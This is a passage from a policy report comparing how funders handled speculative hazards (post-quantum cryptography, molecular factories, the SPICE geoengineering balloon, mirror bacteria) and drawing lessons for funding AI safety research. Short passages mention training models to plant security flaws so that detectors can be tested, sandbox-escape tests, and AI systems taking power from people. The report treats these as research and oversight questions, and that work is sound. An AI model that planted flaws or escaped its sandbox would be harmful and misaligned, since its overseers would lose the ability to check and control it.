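The theorem showed that a certain machine would cause the harm, but not that anyone could build the machine. Sceptics thought tiny errors would ruin any long quantum calculation. In 1995, Shor described a way to correct such errors, and researchers soon proved that long calculations were possible in principle if each component was reliable enough, though engineers still had to make such components.

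There was a good reason to start work anyway. A spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. Governments already have a problem if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until the machine arrives

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years and hospitals need 10 years to change their encryption. If a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in 25 years, the hospitals should already have started. A reviewer who expected it in 25 years could therefore agree on the funding with one who expected it in 15.

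### Paying for replacements

From 2015 to 2018, the EU spent just under €4 million on PQCRYPTO, a project to develop encryption that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. Eindhoven University of Technology led the 11 partners. The applicants did not have to convince reviewers that a large quantum computer would be built by a particular date.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a public call for replacement methods in December 2016. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and did not pay the teams for them. It published the designs and invited everyone to attack them, so rival cryptographers became the most important reviewers. Attackers broke some of the weaker designs within days.

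Others failed much later. Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that he could break one version in a weekend on a laptop. The same year, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another leading candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs were meant to protect against future quantum computers, but existing computers were enough to expose their faults.

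NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. One came from SPHINCS+, which PQCRYPTO researchers had helped design. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup. The research was cheap compared with the changeover, which the White House estimated in 2024 would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years.

At the end of 2026, no publicly known quantum computer can break the RSA keys in common use, but estimates of the machine size needed have fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and about eight hours. In 2025, Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. A forecaster who tracked only the growth of quantum computers would have missed this drop in the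 number of qubits needed.

NIST's three standards remain in force, but nobody has proved that they are secure. Confidence in them still depends on how hard people have tried to break them, whereas Shor's proof of the danger has held for more than 30 years. Two of the standards rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers recently found a new quantum attack on some related lattice problems. It does not break the standards, and NIST said in December 2026 that it was still confident in them.

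### What AI proposals have in common with these cases

| Question | Supersonic aircraft | Recombinant DNA | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed? | Aircraft designs and Concorde | The technique, but no organism known to be dangerous | Small experimental machines |
| Who judged the research? | The Department of Transportation and an outside committee | NIH and its advisory committee | EU reviewers, NIST and rival cryptographers |
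| What evidence did they have? | A chemical mechanism | Animal experiments | A theorem, and attempts to break the replacements |
| What did it cost? | About $20 million | Two or three years' delay at most | Just under €4 million for PQCRYPTO alone |
| What did it find? | A probable loss of ozone, of uncertain size | No infection from the live bacteria | Three standards by 2024, after many failures |

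Some AI safety proposals resemble the polyoma experiment because they create the hazard on purpose under controlled conditions. For example, a team might test a detection tool by planting security flaws in software, or by training a model to plant them. Tests of whether a model breaks out of a sandbox are similar. These proposals also share the experiment's limitation. A tool that catches the flaws planted by one model may miss those planted by a more capable one, just as one weakened strain could not represent all bacteria. A good proposal would include a positive control to show that the test can detect the danger when it is present, as the NIH team did by cutting out the viral DNA and injecting it.

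A funder could also follow the NIST competition by publishing several methods for supervising AI and paying outsiders to defeat them with existing models. ARIA plans similar attacks on its teams' secure software. A method that fails against today's models can be dropped early, as Rainbow and SIKE were, although surviving such attacks would not prove that a method will work on later systems.

Theorems about future AI are harder to rely on than Shor's theorem about quantum computers. His proof assumes that the machine obeys quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades. The economists in the Alignment Project may prove something equally rigorous, but only about AI systems with stable interests. ARIA's machine-checked proofs about software are closer to Shor's in reliability. They concern the finished program, so they hold whether a person or a superhuman AI wrote it. They don't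 establish whether the engineers specified the right properties.

Johnston could assume that nitric oxide from a future aircraft would react just as it did in his laboratory. The team in the example proposal has no comparable established theory of why the trend it measures should continue, but it could still borrow his way of dealing with unknowns. It could, for example, repeat its forecast under several assumptions about how quickly the fault-finding model improves compared with the model it checks. If the method closes less than a tenth of the gap under all of them, nobody should rely on it. If the results range from a tenth to nine tenths, the team knows which assumption to study next.

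Proposals about the goals of a system far beyond human ability have even less support. Researchers can look for warning signs in present models, but they have no mechanism that holds for both those models and the far more capable system, no safe experiment on the system itself, and no theorem that doesn't assume much of the answer. Estimates of how likely such a system is to take power from people have the same problems. Reviewers can still ask whether the argument is valid and what observation would count against it, much as they had to when chemists and engineers disagreed about whether molecular machines were possible.

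## Earlier technologies whose feasibility was disputed: molecular machines, solar geoengineering and mirror bacteria

Reviewers of the research on ozone, DNA and encryption could rely on known chemistry, an animal experiment or a theorem. Other funders have had to deal with proposed machines that build objects molecule by molecule, which many scientists thought impossible. The main dispute over solar geoengineering and mirror bacteria has been whether research would bring a dangerous technology closer.

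### Drexler's molecular factories

In 1981, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would hold molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where a designer wanted. In 1986 he named such machines "assemblers" and wrote that they could join atoms in almost any stable pattern, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. He later favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. Much later than his 1981 proposal, he contributed to Bostrom's ERC project.

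In a study of the risks, Open Philanthropy lists the performance that Drexler expected. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, and factories could double their total capacity in the same time. If a one-kilogram factory copied itself every 2.8 hours, and every copy did the same, ten rounds would produce

2¹⁰ = 1,024 kg

of factories in about 28 hours. Another ten rounds would produce more than 1,000 tonnes. The doubling would stop only when raw materials or energy ran out.

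The best-known fear is "grey goo", tiny machines that consume living things to make more of themselves. Drexler argues that this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design such a machine on purpose. He considers other dangers more likely and nearer, most obviously cheap weapons, since a group with one factory could soon have thousands.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, dismissed the idea of molecular machines because it found no peer-reviewed research suggesting they were possible. But it gave the subject only a couple of pages, which Open Philanthropy suspects dealt with the assemblers proposed in 1986 rather than the factories proposed later. Reviewers of AI proposals might also judge a careful argument by its most popular version.

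### How the National Research Council judged the evidence

The US Congress wanted to know whether molecules that arrange themselves could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review *A Matter of Size*. The committee readily accepted that the method could produce materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision, a harder question that was closer to Drexler's idea.

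One obstacle was error. Molecules that simply fall into place have no way of correcting mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. Suppose each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The chance of a perfect object is then

1 million parts: 0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

10 million parts: 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005 per cent

A one-kilogram object contains far more atoms than that. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid the problem by sorting parts and correcting errors, so the committee did not treat it as proof that molecular factories were impossible.

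The committee found Drexler's case hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the basic ideas experimentally. His calculations used accepted science, but knowing that a structure would be stable is not enough to build it, and the committee did not think his arguments amounted to a research plan yet. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel by rocket, and to studies of space elevators, which would need materials nobody could make. The comparison is fair to both sides, since rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's publication and nobody has built a space elevator.

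The committee therefore declined to predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular factories could become. It advised funders to support researchers who could produce experiments linked to the abstract models. The first experiments should test steps that the long-term goal depends on and preferably have some immediate value.

That advice suits AI proposals because reviewers can follow it without agreeing on whether the final system is possible. It resembles NSF's 2023 rule on testing but is more demanding in one respect. NSF required an experiment on a working system, whereas the committee wanted experiments that would reveal something about the distant goal. The example proposal's tests with weaker and weaker supervisors are meant to do this.

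### A workshop on building with atoms

A year later, the British funder EPSRC tried something similar. In January 2007 it held a workshop on "software control of matter", a topic proposed by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham. The workshop was one of the five-day residential "sandpits" EPSRC had been running since 2004, in which participants form teams, develop ideas and have them reviewed before leaving (EPSRC, 2021).

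EPSRC's call asked whether anyone could design "a device or scheme that can arrange atoms or molecules" according to any blueprint a user chose. EPSRC wanted 20 to 30 workshop participants from physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and set aside £1.5 million for the best projects, according to *Software control of matter at the atomic and molecular scale*, a post on Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines. Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler's designs, directed the workshop and so could not win any of the money.

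Jones did not know whether the goal was achievable. In Soft Machines' *It's all about metamaterials*, he pointed out that the sandpit workshop would have been pointless if the answer had been clear. An ordinary panel might have rejected every proposal on the subject because of that uncertainty. The sandpit had its own risk that participants would start with bold ideas but end up proposing ordinary surface chemistry that could have won a grant anyway.

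Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter* describes the three winners:

| Project | Aim | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Software-controlled assembly of oligomers | A molecular machine that reads a DNA "tape" and joins building blocks in the order it specifies | In 2016, a machine made of DNA that produced short chains in a set order |
| Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines | Working devices assembled by positioning molecules under computer control | A way to find the same tiny particle again in another laboratory |
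| The Matter Compiler | Software to plan and control the assembly of molecules | A design for the software and some calculations |

The first project came closest to its goal. Its machine was to be an artificial version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, according to Christine's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters*. The project's leader, Andrew Turberfield of Oxford, was also behind the 2016 result reported in Brown Group's *DNA nanomachine creates synthetic oligomers* (2016), though other grants may have paid for some of that work. Reaching that result took nine years, whereas a grant of this kind normally lasts three to five.

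The second project's long-term ambition was to build an entire self-operating nanomachine. The grant record, UKRI's *Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines*, lists one publication and compares the team's achievement to locating a football in an area the size of Ireland. This is a useful laboratory technique, but it falls far short of the original ambition. A reviewer who judged the project by that ambition would call it a failure, but would probably call it a reasonable first step if they followed the National Research Council's advice.

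EPSRC also gave Moriarty about £1.5 million over five years, from October 2008, for experiments on building diamond structures atom by atom. He doubted Drexler's claims. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his complaint that nobody had done even one such experiment. His doubt made him a good choice, because a sceptic has every reason to look for a step that fails, and other sceptics are more likely to believe him if he finds that it works. AI funders could similarly invite a computer scientist who distrusts the example proposal's extrapolation to test it.

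### The SPICE balloon

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. One version would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Scientists know that eruptions cool the planet, so the doubts are mainly about delivery, side effects and politics. Opponents fear that even small experiments will make full-scale use more likely, or give governments an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

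EPSRC held a sandpit on geoengineering in March 2010. One of the two projects it produced was Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), led by Matthew Watson of Bristol. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) draws on interviews with people who took part. The call had welcomed social scientists and ethicists, but only two social scientists attended. The head of Friends of the Earth Scotland raised ethical questions at the start, and then the discussion moved on to engineering. According to one participant, wider ethical scrutiny returned only "at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded".

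The SPICE team wanted to float a balloon on a one-kilometre hose and pump about 150 litres of water into the air, as a one-twentieth scale model of a system that might one day deliver particles. Although the water would not have cooled the planet, peer reviewers recommended that EPSRC withhold the money for the test until the team passed a further review, as Parkhill and Pidgeon report. SPICE's laboratory work and computer modelling could continue in the meantime.

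That review, a stage gate, took place in June 2011. The panel included two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and the environmental campaigner from the sandpit. EPSRC asked it to consider both the safety of the test and the "future applications and impacts" of the research, according to Durham University's *Governing science and technology responsibly*. The panel had five criteria and found that the team had met two. For the others, it wanted three things:

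- a plan for informing public debate
- a review of the risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering
- wider discussion with people who had a stake in the subject

The panel's verdict was "pass pending". One member told Murphy and colleagues that, under the panel's agreed rule, failing one criterion meant failing the whole review, which created pressure to avoid the word "fail". Watson took the verdict as a pass with some work still to do. In September, his university and its partners announced that the test would probably take place within months, although the panel had not met again.

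More than 50 organisations then signed a letter demanding that the government cancel the project. EPSRC postponed the test so that the team could do the extra work. The panel never reconvened, and in May 2012 the team called off the test.

People involved have explained the cancellation differently. Watson's two main reasons, according to SRM360's *SPICE*, were that no international agreement governed such research and that two members of the team had applied for a patent on a related delivery system before the project began. The rest of the team learned of the patent about a year into the project and worried that someone could exploit it commercially. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* also reports that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead. Durham, the panel chairman's university, credits his framework for responsible research with the withdrawal, but it was writing to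 demonstrate the influence of its own research. The stage gate's main effect was probably to delay the test until the other problems came to light.

The public was less hostile to the test than the letter suggests. In discussions EPSRC had organised with members of the public, almost all participants would have let the balloon fly, but very few were comfortable with spraying particles into the stratosphere.

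The balloon was the first step towards a delivery system, and only the panel had a chance to ask where it might lead. This justified a review, although one panel member found it absurd to hold a grand one for a balloon that would reveal almost nothing about whether geoengineering works. The mistake was to leave the panel's purpose vague. An AI funder that sets up a stage gate should state whether the panel is judging the experiment, the technology it could lead to, or both. The funder should also allow only two verdicts, "proceed" and "do not proceed yet".

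### ARIA's experiments on climate cooling

ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling programme goes further than SPICE did, with five outdoor experiments. One would thicken Arctic sea ice. Two would spray seawater to make clouds more reflective, and another would use electric charge for the same purpose. The fifth would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back, according to ARIA.

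ARIA has dealt with several of SPICE's problems in advance. It set up an outside oversight committee in late 2024, months before it announced the projects, while EPSRC added its panel after choosing SPICE. Under its governance principles, ARIA also requires open reporting and open intellectual property for work on climate intervention, which should prevent another dispute like the one over the SPICE patent. The lack of international rules is harder for one agency to fix, although the committee's tasks include helping to shape such rules.

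The committee has less formal power than the SPICE panel. It can advise against an experiment or recommend changes, but ARIA's *Oversight and governance* leaves the decision to ARIA. In December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) reviewed the sea-ice experiment and recommended funding it, subject to confirmation that the team had complied with the law, including Indigenous rights, and had continued its discussions with local communities. These conditions were more specific than those for "pass pending", although the wording "Approve, subject to" could have caused the same confusion. ARIA (2025) replied nine days later, and both letters are public.

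ARIA scheduled the ice experiments for January to summer 2026. Early that year, it had completed the assessments only for that project. In April, ARIA (2026) described the programme as still in its early stages. Teams preparing other experiments had to finish consulting local people, submit their plans to the committee and then get the chief executive's approval.

Objections continued into 2026, when a member of the public complained to ARIA about the "scale and implications of atmospheric intervention" and demanded to know what it was releasing and under what law. ARIA answered that it was funding small, controlled experiments and not the use of climate cooling. That is true, but it does not answer people who think that experiments lead to use. ARIA's Oversight Committee had already replied to such critics in *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025),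 saying that any decision to use or ban these methods should rest on as much information as possible.

The UK's rules on environmental information are more useful for learning about ARIA's climate research than about its AI research. ARIA released its contracts with the climate teams in response to requests.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Natural defences recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it.

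In 2019, NSF awarded $4 million to a team at UC San Diego and Yale that wanted to build a mirror cell (Dillon, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). San Diego's share was $2,814,014, and its part of the project ran until August 2023. In the abstract (NSF, 2019), the applicants look forward to being able to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" in biotechnology, medicine and industry. They had therefore thought about safety, but they expected to release the cells eventually.

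In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a long technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to "make clear that they will not support such work", as quoted by GMWatch. Several signatories had previously worked towards mirror life, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, and the warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research.

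The group thought someone could create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, according to slides from a National Academies workshop. These bacteria might infect people, animals and plants, and might spread because the microbes that normally eat bacteria could not digest them. The group expected countermeasures to be possible but probably insufficient.

These estimates rest on arguments about an organism that nobody can study. One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most of its potential food would have the wrong handedness. The group answers that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could adapt the bacterium to eat common ones that do. This shows that the bacterium could survive, but not how fast it would grow outside a laboratory, which could determine whether an infection becomes an epidemic. The immune system may also recognise some features that mirror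 and ordinary bacteria share. Researchers could investigate this safely by exposing immune cells to single mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce.

Much of the current dispute is about how far research should go. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins in quantity, would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites two *Nature* pieces from that year, a commentary by the chemist Ting Zhu on whether this research should stop and a news story on the debate over restrictions. At their workshop the same year, the National Academies discussed possible rules for each milestone on the way to a living cell.

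Public and private funders have responded in different ways. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or that the biology they fund should avoid making it possible. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. A ban is easy to apply to a proposal to build a whole mirror cell, but case-by-case guidance is more useful for work on a mirror ribosome, if someone on the panel understands how that work could lead to a mirror cell.

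### Hazards that nobody studied

Disbelief in a technology can leave its dangers unstudied, and molecular factories are the clearest case. Philip Moriarty thought it would be hard to find people in nanoscience who took the risks seriously, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014). The US planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on nanotechnology in 2015, but none of it on a focused effort to develop these factories. Academics studying the ethics of nanotechnology mostly looked at existing materials.

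This neglect has done no visible harm so far, because nobody has built a molecular factory. In the same interview, Moriarty said that building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom would take about 30 years even in an optimistic forecast. The people Open Philanthropy consulted thought a careful observer would almost certainly see dangerous progress coming, unless someone worked in secret. Paying a few people to watch the field was probably better value than a large safety programme.

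This approach is less reliable for AI funders. Dalrymple followed AI progress closely in his job at ARIA, but it still overtook his plans within two years. Several dangers that NSF's applicants could only imagine in 2023 had appeared in working models by 2026. A funder that waits for clear signs may have too little time to run a competition, let alone a three-year project.

The risks of mirror bacteria were neglected even though NSF believed in the technology enough to fund it. Most scientists who had considered mirror life assumed that it would hardly interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless. An immunologist or an ecologist on the review panel might have questioned that assumption five years before the warning. This is a reason for AI funders to ask someone who studies how AI systems fail to review proposals for more capable systems, as well as proposals about safety.

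Opponents of solar geoengineering mostly objected because they thought it might work well enough for someone to use it, so doubts about feasibility explain little of the opposition. In AI safety, such doubts probably matter most in open competitions, where a panel of general computer scientists can reject a proposal about superhuman AI as fanciful. AISI's applicants did not have to overcome that doubt.

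### When studying a hazard brings it closer

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a campaign group, made this complaint about the 2007 workshop. It said the workshop's three projects brought molecular factories closer while governments had no policy for them, a gap that "could be calamitous", as ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap* reports. Results since then suggest the projects brought such factories very little closer. Jones later estimated that significantly enlarging the field would take about $150 million over ten years, roughly 50 times what the workshop awarded.

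Research that speeds up a technology can still be worth funding if it speeds up the protection more. What matters is the lead time:

lead = years until the technology arrives − years until the safeguard is ready

Suppose an AI system will arrive in ten years and its safeguard will take nine, so the lead is one year. One project would bring the safeguard forward by three years and the system by one:

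(10 − 1) − (9 − 3) = 3 years

Another would bring the safeguard forward by one year and the system by three:

(10 − 3) − (9 − 1) = −1 year

The second project would make things worse because the system would be built before the safeguard, even though its applicants could honestly call it safety research.

The example proposal could have this side effect. Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that graders approve of, which works poorly when no grader can judge the work. If the team's method lets a student grade difficult legal arguments, a company can use it to make a model better at law. The Stanford project on optimisers has a similar problem, since a procedure that steers training towards safer outcomes might also make training more efficient. A theorem about when an AI system has a reason to lie would probably help a company less.

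The team might reply that a £1 million grant will hardly speed up companies that spend billions on AI. This is a good argument, but if companies would soon find the method without the team, the grant adds little to safety either. An applicant can claim a large benefit and a negligible side effect only by explaining why companies would neglect the safety part. Companies might neglect measurements of how supervision fails, for example, because they gain little from publishing the limits of their own checks.

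### What funders ask about side effects

Some public funders have asked applicants about the wider consequences of their research, but mostly outside AI:

| Rule or competition | What applicants had to address | Does it cover research that speeds up the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC's stage gate for SPICE, 2011 | The safety of the test, and future uses and effects of the technology | Yes |
| NSF's synthetic-cell call | Social, ethical and safety issues, as part of the project | Partly |
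| UKRI's guidance on misuse | Whether others could misuse the research, now including mirror biology | Only where misuse is the danger |
| ARIA's cancelled AI competition | Governance, security and control of the organisation's inventions | Partly |
| NSF's AI safety programme, 2023 | The safety of the learning system in the project | No |
| AISI's Alignment Project, 2025 | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team | No |

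In its synthetic-cell call, since replaced, NSF wanted safety and ethics to be an "integrated component of the project". An AI call could borrow that wording but would have to be more specific, because an applicant could satisfy the wording alone by describing secure computers and careful staff, without considering who else might use the results.

EPSRC has had a general policy on responsible innovation since 2013, partly as a result of SPICE. It encourages researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purpose, engage with other people and act on what they learn. The policy could cover an AI proposal in one of EPSRC's open competitions, but "anticipate" is broad, and computer scientists may think first of biased software or lost jobs.

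A more precise question would be, "Who could use your results to make AI more capable, and why do you expect the gain in safety to be larger?" Reviewers could compare the answer with the research plan without needing an exact forecast. They would notice if a team promised a safeguard but planned to spend most of its money on training a stronger model.

The example team could publish its measurements in full but withhold the details of how it trained the fault-finding model. That would help companies less, but it would also make the results harder for other researchers to check. AISI asked applicants for practical results that others could use, so a reviewer might mark the team down for its caution. If AISI adds a question about side effects, it will also have to decide how much secrecy to accept.
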